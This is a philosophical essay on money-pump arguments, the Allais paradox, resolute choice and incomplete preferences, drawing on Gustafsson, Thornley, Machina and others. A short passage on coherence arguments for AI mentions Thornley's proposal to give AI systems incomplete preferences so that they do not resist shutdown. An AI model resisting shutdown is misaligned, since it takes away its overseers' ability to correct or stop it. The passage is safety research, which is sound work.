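Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that this happens to anyone who violates independence, whether or not the violation looks like Allais's. The coin example shows why. If the chance of getting a third gamble affects how an agent ranks two others, learning that she won't get the third will change her ranking, and she may prefer to choose before she finds out.

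People sometimes have good reasons to avoid information. Someone reading a detective novel doesn't want to know who did it, and someone at risk of an untreatable disease may not want the test result, because the news itself would spoil the story or cause distress. The Allais chooser has no such reason to avoid learning that the coin landed tails, since that is the result she was hoping for. She avoids the news because of what she would choose after hearing it, which seems much harder to defend.

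She has one way out, which is to refuse to multiply probabilities when combining lotteries. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's argument assumes that combining two lotteries means multiplying out their probabilities. If she rejected that assumption, she would treat a coin flip followed by 1B as different from a 45% chance of $5 million settled in a single draw.

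Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studied such agents, who value a gamble in stages. If the chooser with r(p) = p/(2 − p) valued gambles this way, she would first score 1B at 0.982 and then multiply by r(½), or one third, for the coin flip. The coin flip followed by 1B would score 0.327, compared with 0.333 for the coin flip followed by 1A. She would no longer want to stop herself from swapping, so she would decline the dealer's offer and lose nothing.

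However, she would still score a single draw with a 45% chance of $5 million at 0.348, so she would pay to have the coin flip and the draw for 1B announced together instead of one after the other, although this changes none of the prizes. Dillenberger connects Allais-type behaviour with this preference for learning everything at once, and cites experiments in which people are more averse to risks they see as resolving gradually. She escapes the pump only by caring about when she learns the results, and paying for a joint announcement leaves her with less money in every state.

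### A pump for the classic Allais gambles

The gambles with chances of 90% and 45% are convenient because the choice after tails is the first pair. In the classic version, with its 100 tickets, the later choice matches neither original pair. If the agent learned that she held one of tickets 1–11, she would choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and we can't infer which she would prefer from either of the two classic choices.

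Rhoda squares probabilities and has utilities of 0, 1 and 2. For her, a 10/11 chance of $5 million scores 1.65 and a certain $1 million scores 1, so she would gamble. The independence pump therefore works on her, even though she never reverses her preference in the other version. Suppose she holds 3A, a guaranteed $1 million. The dealer announces that if her ticket is one of the first eleven, she will be able to swap her million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She can pay $1 now to remove that option.

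Rhoda knows that she would accept the swap, so declining to pay the dollar amounts to choosing 3B, which she likes less than 3A. She therefore pays the dollar to keep herself from swapping later. She now has $999,999 for certain, when she could have had $1 million for certain by turning down both offers.

If she preferred the certain million after learning that she held one of the first eleven tickets, the dealer would start her with 4B instead and offer her the million later. Neither version would work on someone who had no preference between the two at that point. Gustafsson has another pump for this case, the constant-outcomes money pump, which adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. It uses only the two preferences that make up the Allais pattern, 3A over 3B and 4B over 4A.

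The dealer gives the agent a coin flip between 4A and 3B, the two gambles she likes less. After the flip, the dealer will offer, for $2, to swap 4A for 4B or 3B for 3A. She would accept either offer. Alternatively, she can pay $1 at the start to keep the coin flip and receive no more offers.

If she declines to pay the $1, she will end up with a coin flip between 4B and 3A and be $2 poorer. But that coin flip and one between 4A and 3B both give her an overall 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The only difference is the price, so she pays $1 to avoid paying $2. If she had turned down every offer, she would have kept the original coin flip for free and been a dollar better off in every state.

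This pump needs one assumption that the independence pump doesn't: the agent prefers the same chances at a lower price. This preference follows from stochastic dominance, which Buchak accepts, so a defender of risk-weighted expected utility can't easily object to it.

### What the pumps assume

The step from these examples to the irrationality of Allais preferences rests on several assumptions:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at choices she can reach without having already acted irrationally.
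- The rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on options already passed. This is decision-tree separability.
- If the agent prefers one thing to another, there is some amount, however small, that she would give up to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

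Some people object to backward induction because it can require an agent to trust her future self even after that self has acted irrationally. Gustafsson's pumps avoid this problem because paying ends the series of choices. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is rational for the Allais chooser to decline the first offer. She could then reach the second choice without having made a mistake, so she could expect to follow her preferences there and take 1A. But in that case declining amounts to choosing 2A, which she likes less than 2B minus a dollar, so declining is irrational, contrary to the supposition.

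The assumption that an agent will pay something to get what it prefers excludes agents who have Allais preferences but won't give up anything to satisfy them. An agent might be so close to indifference that it wouldn't pay a penny to switch, but the dealer could charge a tenth of a penny instead. If an agent claimed to prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million but wouldn't pay any amount for it, it would be unclear what the preference consisted of.

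Most defenders of Allais preferences will want to reject the assumption of separability. It requires the agent, once the coin has landed tails, to compare 1A and 1B as if heads had never been possible. If she still took into account the risk she had run, or stuck to a plan she had made beforehand (resolute choice), she could keep 1B and lose nothing.

Even with all five assumptions, the independence pump works only on an agent whose preference reverses. Suppose she prefers 1A to 1B but is indifferent between 2A and 2B. She violates independence as economists usually state it, but she has no reason to pay the dealer. Gustafsson extends the pump to her by making 1A slightly worse. She presumably still prefers a certain $999,999 to 1B. But a 50% chance of $999,999 is worse than 2A, and she is indifferent between 2A and 2B, so she must prefer 2B to that gamble. Her preference now reverses, and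 the dealer can exploit her. This extension relies on transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. To cover every violation of independence, Gustafsson also needs completeness, which has its own, more complicated money pump.

### The objection that nobody makes these offers

Most people will never meet a dealer who offers to move a switch for a penny or to go away for a dollar. The dealer in Yudkowsky's story also couldn't get rich from one customer. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post noted that the trick works only once, because repeating it would mean taking away the certainty the customer had just paid for, and she would object. If the danger is this remote, why should anyone give up a preference that feels right?

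Gustafsson replies that the likelihood of the offers is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she is in. If her preferences would make her pay for nothing in some possible situation, they are flawed whether or not she meets the dealer. He adds that a money-pump argument isn't meant to show that the preferences are likely to have bad effects.

That protects the argument from the objection, but it also limits whom the argument can persuade. It may convince someone who wants her preferences to be consistent with one another, but someone who only wants her life to go well could accept every step and still reasonably ask how often the problem will come up.

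Appealing to every possible situation is also risky, because some situations cause trouble for everyone. Suppose a dealer offers an agent an endless series of trades, each of which gives her a little more money than the last. She can stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she must hand back all the money and pay a fee. Stopping at any point is a dominated strategy, because she would have more money if she stopped one trade later, but never stopping loses her money. Nobody would conclude from this that it is irrational to prefer more money to less.

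In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that foresight at least protects the agent from paying the fee, since if she expected to accept every trade, she would refuse the first. He concludes that only paying for something one could have kept is a sign of irrationality. She forgoes a sure gain, but she doesn't do that. This saves the money-pump argument, but it means that choosing a dominated strategy is not always a mistake. The Allais pumps pass this stricter test because they are finite and the agent does pay her dollar.

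A more practical reply is that the loss can occur without a dealer. For example, an inventor has a 50% chance of getting a patent. If she gets it, she can sell it for $1 million or develop the product herself, with a 90% chance of making $5 million. While she waits for the decision, she prefers to plan on developing the product, because neither plan guarantees her any money. But she knows that if she gets the patent, she will want to take the certain million, so she pays a lawyer to write a contract committing her to develop the product.

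She is in the same position as the agent who pays the dealer to go away. Whatever the patent office decides, and whether or not the product succeeds, she is worse off by the lawyer's fee than if she had skipped the contract and developed the product anyway. Yet the lawyer charged a normal price for routine work, and nobody tried to exploit her.

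## Whether sticking to a plan removes the loss

The inventor would save the lawyer's fee if she could decide to develop the product and then do it. Decision-tree separability prevents this because it requires her, once she has a patent, to disregard the earlier risk of not getting one. If she can reasonably reject separability, she can keep her preference for certainty without paying the fee.

### Four ways to face the dollar

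Gustafsson's independence pump is a lock-in problem where the agent can pay $1 to rule out swapping 1B for a guaranteed million if the coin lands tails. Her outcome depends on how she connects the two choices.

A myopic chooser, who looks at one choice at a time, sees no reason to pay a dollar for a gamble she already holds, so she declines. If the coin lands tails, she takes the million.

A naive chooser compares complete plans and starts the best one without asking whether she will finish it. She declines, intending to keep 1B, but on tails she compares the remaining options and also takes the million. The naive and myopic choosers don't always act alike. If a dollar today bought the right to purchase a $100 bill for $50 tomorrow, the naive chooser would pay it, but the myopic chooser wouldn't, because she ignores tomorrow's purchase.

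A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, so she pays the dollar. A resolute chooser declines to pay, intending to keep 1B. If the coin lands tails, she does keep it, although she would have taken the million if she had made no plan.

| Chooser | First offer | On tails | What she gets | Score before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Declines | Takes the million | 2A | 0.333 |
| Naive | Declines | Takes the million | 2A | 0.333 |
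| Sophisticated | Pays $1 | Has no choice | 2B minus $1 | Just under 0.348 |
| Resolute | Declines | Keeps 1B | 2B | 0.348 |

The scores are for the chooser with r(p) = p/(2 − p), who values the last $4 million a fifth as much as the first million. Only the sophisticated chooser follows a dominated strategy, but she does better than the myopic and naive choosers according to the ranking that all four choosers share before the flip.

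So foresight doesn't guarantee safety from money pumps. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, originally listed sophisticated choice as a way to escape them, but its author qualified the claim after Thornley objected. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024) shows that foresight also protects agents with cyclic preferences from only some money pumps.

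Only the resolute chooser gets 2B without paying for it, but on tails she has to turn down a certain $1 million when she would rather take it. The sacrifice is small in this example, because 1B gives her a 90% chance of $5 million and she would need about 90.9% to like it as much as the certain million.

### Hammond's argument from separable choice

Peter Hammond's 1988 argument explains why the trouble isn't limited to this one problem. It uses three conditions. The first is separability, which economists call "consequentialism", though it has nothing to do with the moral theory of that name. The second is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan she judged best at the start. The third is reduction, which means that she ranks plans as she would rank the one-stage gambles with the same overall chances.

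Suppose an agent prefers gamble L to gamble M, and a chance event gives her the choice between them with probability p and a third gamble N otherwise. By separability, she takes L if she reaches the choice, since N is no longer possible and she prefers L to M. By dynamic consistency, "take L" must also be the plan she judged best at the start. By reduction, she prefers a gamble that mixes L with N to one that mixes M with N in the same proportions. This holds for any N and any positive p, so her preferences satisfy independence.

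Anyone who violates independence must therefore give up one of the three conditions. The myopic and naive choosers give up dynamic consistency, and the resolute chooser gives up separability. The sophisticated chooser carries out her plan, but she passes over the plan with the best overall chances because she doesn't expect to follow it, so she doesn't rank plans as she ranks gambles.

*On The Independence Axiom* stresses that Hammond's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. This is logically correct, since the resolute chooser violates independence and loses nothing. But it helps her only if a sensible person can reject separability. In an online discussion of his book, Gustafsson defends separability by saying that an option the agent could have had earlier should not concern her now, because she can no longer get it.

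### Risks already borne

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) argues that this way of testing an agent assumes the point at issue. An agent who violates independence does not accept that the branches of a gamble can be valued separately. If we delete the heads branch once the coin lands tails and ask what she wants from the remainder, we treat her as though she did. For her, a risk she has borne can still affect what she wants now, even if it came to nothing, just as yesterday's dinner can affect what someone wants to eat today.

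In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than hand it to either. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good results is as good as each of them. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. Separability implies that he is right, but Abigail could say the same if she lost the next toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. His mother refuses, because he has already had his chance.

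Most people will side with the mother. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain her reason for not tossing again. If she tossed again whenever Benjamin lost, his overall chance would be three quarters and Abigail's one quarter, which would undo the fairness the toss was meant to provide.

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a version in which the mother can either give a whole treat to a third child or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin for a slightly smaller one. She chooses the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, giving the whole treat to the third child would do a little more good than giving the smaller one to the winner. But if she did that, the toss would never have given anyone a real chance. They conclude that she still has a reason to give the smaller treat to the winner, and that she can foresee acting on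 that reason. She is then both sophisticated and resolute, a combination that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

It is much less clear that sticking to a plan helps the Allais chooser. The mother's toss gave her children something that she would destroy by ignoring the result, but the Allais chooser's toss gave her nothing like that. She wanted to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, or the regret of having given up a sure thing, and on tails she can avoid both by taking the million. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think that separability holds for her, and that sticking to her plan would defeat her purpose.

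They recommend that she give up reduction instead. She can prefer 2B to 2A when she has to pick one outright, and still plan to take the million when she will see the coin before choosing. She then has no reason to pay the dollar. Hill (2013) supports a move of this kind in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*. He argues that dynamic consistency concerns the contingencies an agent foresees and plans for, not those a theorist picks out. On this understanding, he argues, an agent can respect both consistency and separability without maximising expected utility.

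This removes the loss in the lock-in problem without requiring willpower. But the agent now values the same chances of the same prizes differently depending on whether she chooses before or after a coin lands. That is close to the earlier proposal that she refuse to multiply out probabilities, and it will seem just as strange to anyone who objected to that proposal as strange.

### McClennen's case for resolve

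The philosopher Edward McClennen took the more direct route in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His "resolute" agent considers the whole decision tree, picks the plan with the best overall prospects and carries it out without reconsidering at each step. The argument for being resolute is practical, since a resolute inventor ends up richer than a sophisticated one by the full lawyer's fee, whether or not she gets the patent.

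This should worry defenders of expected utility, who argue that an agent should not have certain preferences because, whatever happens, they leave her with less than she could have had. By the same standard, an agent with those preferences should not be merely sophisticated. The comparison counts against combining Allais preferences with separable choice, and she can avoid the combination by dropping either one.

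Ordinary temptation raises the same puzzle. Thoma (2018) explains in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* that someone who resists temptation without paying for a device to bind herself seems to do better by her own standards. Yet resisting requires her to act against the preference she has while tempted.

Resolve, though, requires the agent to remember the plan, be able to act on it, and know beforehand that she will. Suppose the chooser in the table thinks there is a 1% chance that she will give in on tails. Before the flip, that possibility is as bad for her as losing about 0.03 percentage points of her chance of $5 million, or roughly $1,650 on average. She should therefore pay the dealer's dollar unless she trusts herself almost completely. A person of ordinary reliability can use resolve to avoid large fees but will often do better to pay small ones.

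### What resolve might consist of

*Money-Pump Arguments* claims that resolve looks attractive only until someone asks how it works. If the coin has landed tails and the agent has planned to keep 1B, we still need to explain why she would keep it.

She might stick to the plan by acting against her preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a full description of the outcomes already includes everything she cares about. If she still prefers the million, she has no reason left to choose 1B. She might object that the plan gives her more than she would have had without it. He replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, when the alternative was 2A or a lost dollar, but that once the coin lands tails, the alternative is a certain million.

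Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a defender an answer that depends on whether the agent cares about gambles for their own sake or only for their possible outcomes. If she values them for their own sake, ending up with less money doesn't prove that she has done badly by her own standards. If she cares only about outcomes, her preference for 1A over 1B is a view about how best to pursue them, and she can form that view about the whole plan instead of the part that remains. Keeping 1B then breaks a rule of thumb for choosing gambles but doesn't conflict with anything she ultimately wants.

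This seems to me the wrong basis for the whole defence, but it does weaken the charge that she is acting against herself. It also changes what we take rationality to require. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has proposed that the standards of practical rationality should apply directly to a series of choices. Thoma (2024) calls this proposal revisionary, because many decision theorists believe that every requirement of rationality applies to an agent at a single moment.

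Alternatively, the agent might change her preference when she adopts the plan, so that she wants 1B on tails. Gustafsson answers that having to replace her preferences to avoid paying is evidence against the ones she started with. He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that the original problem didn't include. If we include it, we can also attach a cost to it, and if that cost is more than a dollar, she will pay the dealer instead.

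She can reply that she changes her preference only on this one branch, and that she does so because the change is better by her original preferences. Tomorrow she will again take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. But on the branch where it matters, she ranks both pairs of gambles as an expected utility maximiser might, so she concedes a good deal by giving this reply.

Another possibility is that adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this hard to believe, since people who have made up their minds can usually still do otherwise. Some people may have habits or scruples so strong that they can't. But they already have, for free, the lock that the dealer is selling, so they never face the problem as he set it up.

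Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans, and so prefer "1B, having kept my plan" to "$1 million, having broken it". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because whatever made the plan attractive is gone by the time the coin lands, and having once decided to do something isn't in itself a reason to do it. He says the same about an agent who simply hates being money pumped, because by the time she could act on that hatred, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

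That seems too strict as a general rule. People reasonably care about keeping promises, and Machina's mother cares about a coin toss that is over. But in the first case someone is relying on the promise, and in the second a child has already had a fair chance. A private plan to hold on to a gamble involves nothing comparable, so the Allais chooser would have to value steadfastness itself. Some people do, but their taste for certainty doesn't justify it.

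### The plan that was never open

Perhaps the sophisticated chooser does not need resolve, because a plan to say no twice was never an option for her, just as a diet is not an option for someone who is certain to break it.

Gustafsson agrees that her first choice may well be rational, but he objects to her preferences because they prevent her from bringing about the better plan.

This argument need not extend to people who pay to avoid temptation. Suppose a man pays a friend to hide the biscuits because he knows he will want them at midnight. Like the Allais chooser, he can't rely on himself and pays for something he could have had for free, but few people would say that his preferences at noon are irrational. His preferences change between noon and midnight, and we can blame the loss on that change. The Allais chooser ranks gambles by the same rule before and after the coin lands, so we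 can't explain her loss by a change in her tastes.

Even so, she can't bring about the plan partly because she chooses separably. A resolute agent with the same ranking of gambles could say no twice. Gustafsson's reply therefore depends on his case against resolve, which rests mainly on his objection to acting against a present preference.

### A couple who remember the other branch

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, has defended a rule that violates independence. It applies to an agent made up of several parties or competing concerns. It combines the parties' expected utilities by a geometric average, which for two equally weighted parties is the square root of the product. A product is small if either number is small, so the rule favours options that leave no party much worse off than the others.

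His example is a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston, with a geometric average of 0.316 against 0.245 for Atlanta. But they have to decide what to do if the job falls through. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 0.28 and Bob 0.82, for an average of 0.479. Planning on Boston gives Alice 0.20 and Bob 0.90, for an average of 0.424. The chance of California has reversed their preference between Atlanta and Boston.

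The job does fall through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. By separability they should accept, since they prefer Boston when those are the only two cities. Garrabrant says they will refuse, because Bob was very likely to get what he wanted and Atlanta was Alice's share of the arrangement. The couple are happy to carry out the arrangement, so nobody can charge them for switching. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment in which he argues more generally that arguments for utility assume that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". *On Money-Pump Arguments* similarly criticizes Gustafsson's book for relying on separability.

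A critic could reply that Alice and Bob are two people honouring a bargain, which doesn't show that a single agent should have such preferences. If Bob could compensate Alice with money, they might both do better by moving to Boston, although Garrabrant assumes that the decision is too big for that. The critic could also count "Atlanta, after Bob nearly got California" as a different outcome from "Atlanta", in which case independence may still hold.

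I find the example convincing as a defence of keeping a fair bargain, for the same reason I find Machina's example of the mother convincing. It is less convincing as a defence for someone who is satisfying only her own taste for certainty. With a single party, there is nothing to average geometrically, so the rule becomes expected utility.

### Does a resolute agent still have Allais preferences?

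*On The Independence Axiom* describes a way for an agent to be resolute without acting against her preferences or revising them. The agent ranks only complete courses of events. If the coin lands tails, she wants to keep 1B, as she did before the flip, because it belongs to the course she ranked highest. Her preference for 1A over 1B applies only when those gambles are the whole problem.

On this account she still has Allais preferences, since she takes 1A when offered the first pair and 2B when offered the second. But she no longer always prefers a certain million to 1B, and Gustafsson's pump relies on that stronger preference to get her to swap on tails.

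The first pair is never the whole problem an agent faces, because the offer might not have come. Suppose that a resolute agent follows the plan she would have made if she had thought about the offer in advance, as Garrabrant's couple would, and that she would have got nothing without the offer. For the chooser with r(p) = p/(2 − p), planning to take 1B beats planning to take the million whenever the chance of receiving the offer was below eight ninths. A surprise offer of a certain million is far less likely than that, so she should turn down the million and take the gamble. Her preference for certainty would affect her choice only if she had been nearly certain all along of getting the offer.

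She can avoid this result by following only the plans she made and deciding afresh on any offer she had not planned for. This lets her keep the Allais choices in their familiar form. But whether she should take a certain million today then depends on whether she happened to think about it last week.

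## Whether every agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility

A resolute agent can keep her Allais preferences and never follow a dominated strategy, but she may have to turn down a guaranteed million when she would rather take it. An agent who violates completeness instead of independence may be able to avoid dominated strategies without ever turning down an option she would rather take. If she can, she is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy in some situation.

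The claim seems to go back to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He illustrated it with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes money on taxis. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the traveller to suggest a general theorem that any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following dominated strategies. Yudkowsky has written that there is a family of such theorems, all pointing to expected utility.

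Most people who argue about this claim want to know what advanced AI systems would be like. If capable systems don't throw away things they want, and only expected utility maximisers avoid doing so, then we can predict that capable systems will maximise something. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a link of this kind, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives such theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility. According to a summary by Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what a maximiser would do. Thornley has a practical interest in the question because he has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,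 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences on safety grounds.

### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the results people cite for the general claim and argues that none establishes it. Most of these results don't mention dominated strategies.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Is there a sure loss or dominance? |
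|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences, with known probabilities | The agent can be represented as maximising expected utility | No |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences among propositions | A similar representation | No |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No |
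| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Incoherent beliefs, or incoherent revisions of them, lead to a sure loss | Yes |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences, with utilities | Every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so she spends $1.20 to collect $1. The guaranteed loss is a good reason for her confidence in the two outcomes to add up to 100%, but it puts no limits on her preferences. For example, Rhoda, who weights each chance by its square, can still have consistent beliefs about the weather.

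The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to the general claim. Suppose a shopkeeper can stock umbrellas, sunglasses or some of each. Umbrellas are worth 10 units of utility to her if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and sunglasses are worth the reverse. A mixed stock is worth 4 either way.

She could do better by tossing a coin between umbrellas and sunglasses, which is worth 5 on average whatever the weather. The mixed stock is therefore dominated. It is also never the best choice, because for any probability of rain, either umbrellas or sunglasses have an expected value of at least 5. If the mixed stock were worth 6 in either weather, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any probability of rain between 40% and 60%. Wald's theorem generalises this by showing that, with finitely many states and actions,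 a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive probability.

Thornley objects that the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The example also assumes that the shopkeeper values a coin toss at its average. Rhoda would value an even chance of 10 at only 2.5, so she would prefer to keep the mixed stock worth 4. The theorem supplies probabilities for an agent who already averages utilities when the chances are known, so it can't show someone with Allais preferences that she ought to average utilities.

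Omohundro gave his own derivation, but Thornley finds that it overlooks completeness. It assumes that an agent without circular preferences must be able to rank all her options. Its argument about uncertainty simplifies one by the economist Jerry Green, who assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence.

### Preferential gaps

Someone can pick one of two options without preferring it or being indifferent between them. This undermines a common defence of completeness, reported in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), that anyone faced with two options will end up with one of them. In 1962 Robert Aumann, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023).

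Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to the first pot, she will prefer it, so she was indifferent. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference, in which case she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

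No utility function can represent these preferences. The egg would need the same utility as the album, and so would the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but she prefers to have the dollar. Her preferences can, however, be represented by several utility functions together, where she prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. One function might give the egg a much higher utility than the album and another the reverse, while both give either item a higher utility with an extra dollar. Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from one standard set of axioms leads to a representation of this general kind.

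An agent has a gap between two options only if it would still rank neither as at least as good as the other after comparing them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson compares an agent to a calculator, which can add two numbers without having stored their sum. Similarly, an agent can have a preference between two options that it hasn't yet compared. One commenter on Thornley's essay expected that a capable agent would think harder and work out which option it valued more. That may often happen, but an agent that can settle the comparison this way didn't have a gap.

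### A money pump she can refuse

Suppose she owns the egg (A). A dealer offers to swap it for the album (B), and tells her that if she accepts, he will then offer to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). She prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. She could therefore accept both offers without ever choosing something she liked less than the alternative. She would then have A− when she could have kept A.

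The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Its weakness is that the agent can avoid a loss by keeping the egg, or by taking the album and refusing the second offer.

Thornley proposes that such agents follow a general policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they previously turned down. An agent who has given up A for B must then refuse A−, because she likes it less than A. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so refusing it doesn't go against her preferences.

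He argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she uses backward induction. Suppose it did. She would have turned down X and would now face Y and Z. The policy would forbid Y because she prefers X to Y, so she would have to take Z although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. She would therefore have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, and she would not have turned it down.

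The policy needs a qualification when luck is involved. Suppose an agent turns down $50 in favour of a lottery ticket she prefers, and the ticket wins nothing. If someone then offers her $49, under the policy as first stated, she must refuse it because she turned down $50. After a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice, so she can take the $49.

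John Wentworth, who writes about theories of agency, had earlier suggested a simpler policy of trading only for things she prefers to what she has. This would protect her from the dealer above, but it would fail if the dealer offered to swap her egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. She would refuse the first swap and keep the egg, when she could have had the egg and the dollar.

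### Gustafsson's precaution pump

Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, meant to force the agent to pay. The agent again starts with the egg and knows every offer in advance. Her gap between the egg and the album is wide enough to remain if the album comes with a dollar less or the egg with two dollars less.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | She gets offer 2 |
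| 2 | Egg minus $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | She keeps the egg |

At the fourth offer, she might choose either the egg or the album minus a dollar. So if she declines the third offer, she risks getting the album minus a dollar when she could have had the album, and she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Gustafsson argues that she should take the album to avoid that risk.

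This makes the second offer a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might take either. So if she declines the first offer, she risks getting the egg minus $2, and again no other outcome she might get is better than the egg minus $1. She pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by declining four times.

The argument depends on a principle of precaution, which forbids risking something worse than you could have now if there is no chance of something better. To defend it, Gustafsson begins with an agent who declines the album and then takes the album minus a dollar. This sequence is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be. Decision-tree separability rules out the second, because the album is no longer available and she doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus a dollar, so the first must be irrational. He adds that whether a choice is rational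 can't depend on what the agent will do later, so declining the album is irrational even if she would then have kept the egg.

An agent who follows Thornley's policy does not need this precaution. After declining the album, she would not accept the album minus a dollar, and after declining to pay $1, she would not pay $2. She can safely refuse the first offer and finish with either the egg or the album.

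Gustafsson replies that she has no reason to follow such a policy when the time comes. She meant to avoid the album minus a dollar because she could have had the album, but by the fourth offer the album is gone, and its loss is a sunk cost. If she doesn't prefer the egg, he sees nothing irrational about her departing from the plan.

They disagree about separability, but they also use it for different purposes. Gustafsson needs the claim that an option an agent has already passed up can't make her present choice irrational. Predicting how capable agents will behave requires the further claim that passed-up options won't in fact affect what they choose. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the prediction could fail, because an agent may reliably do something that rationality permits but doesn't require.

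Resolve is also much less demanding for the owner of the egg, who only has to break a tie, than for the Allais chooser, who has to give up something she wants at the time. Gustafsson's principle requires the owner to pay a dollar for protection against a choice even if she is certain she won't make it, and it is hard to see why she should.

Another commenter objected that the principle treats options an agent can't compare as if she were indifferent between them. Suppose she can choose either a good banana or a gamble that will almost certainly give her an apple but carries a tiny risk of a slightly worse banana. If she is indifferent between the apple and the good banana, that risk is a reason to take the good banana. If she can't compare them, it is much less clear that so small a risk should decide her choice.

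### The critics' replies

Several critics said that Thornley's title was misleading, because the theorems exist and tell us something about coherent agents even if they need assumptions. One critic compared the essay to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because one could reject the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that no theorem supports the general claim.

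The general claim was supposed to persuade people who had not already accepted the axioms. A theorem that assumes some of those axioms can't do that, although the critics are right that it is still a theorem.

Others thought Thornley was attacking a view nobody holds. They argued that an AI system could be extremely powerful and still depart from expected utility in some trivial matter that never arose. Thornley replied that he was not relying on such cases. The agent with the egg avoids dominated strategies in every situation, including those designed to exploit her.

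Another objection was that his argument would work equally well for a rock, which has no preferences and so can't choose a dominated option. He answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, in which case its preferences are complete. The owner of the egg prefers some things to others and acts on those preferences.

The most interesting reply is that if she faces enough choices, an observer may be unable to tell her from an agent with complete preferences. After choosing the egg over the album, for example, she must refuse the album minus a dollar, just as if she had preferred the egg all along. Thornley accepts this, but says that it may take a very long time or never happen. Until then, she can still choose the album plus a dollar over the egg after choosing the egg over the album.

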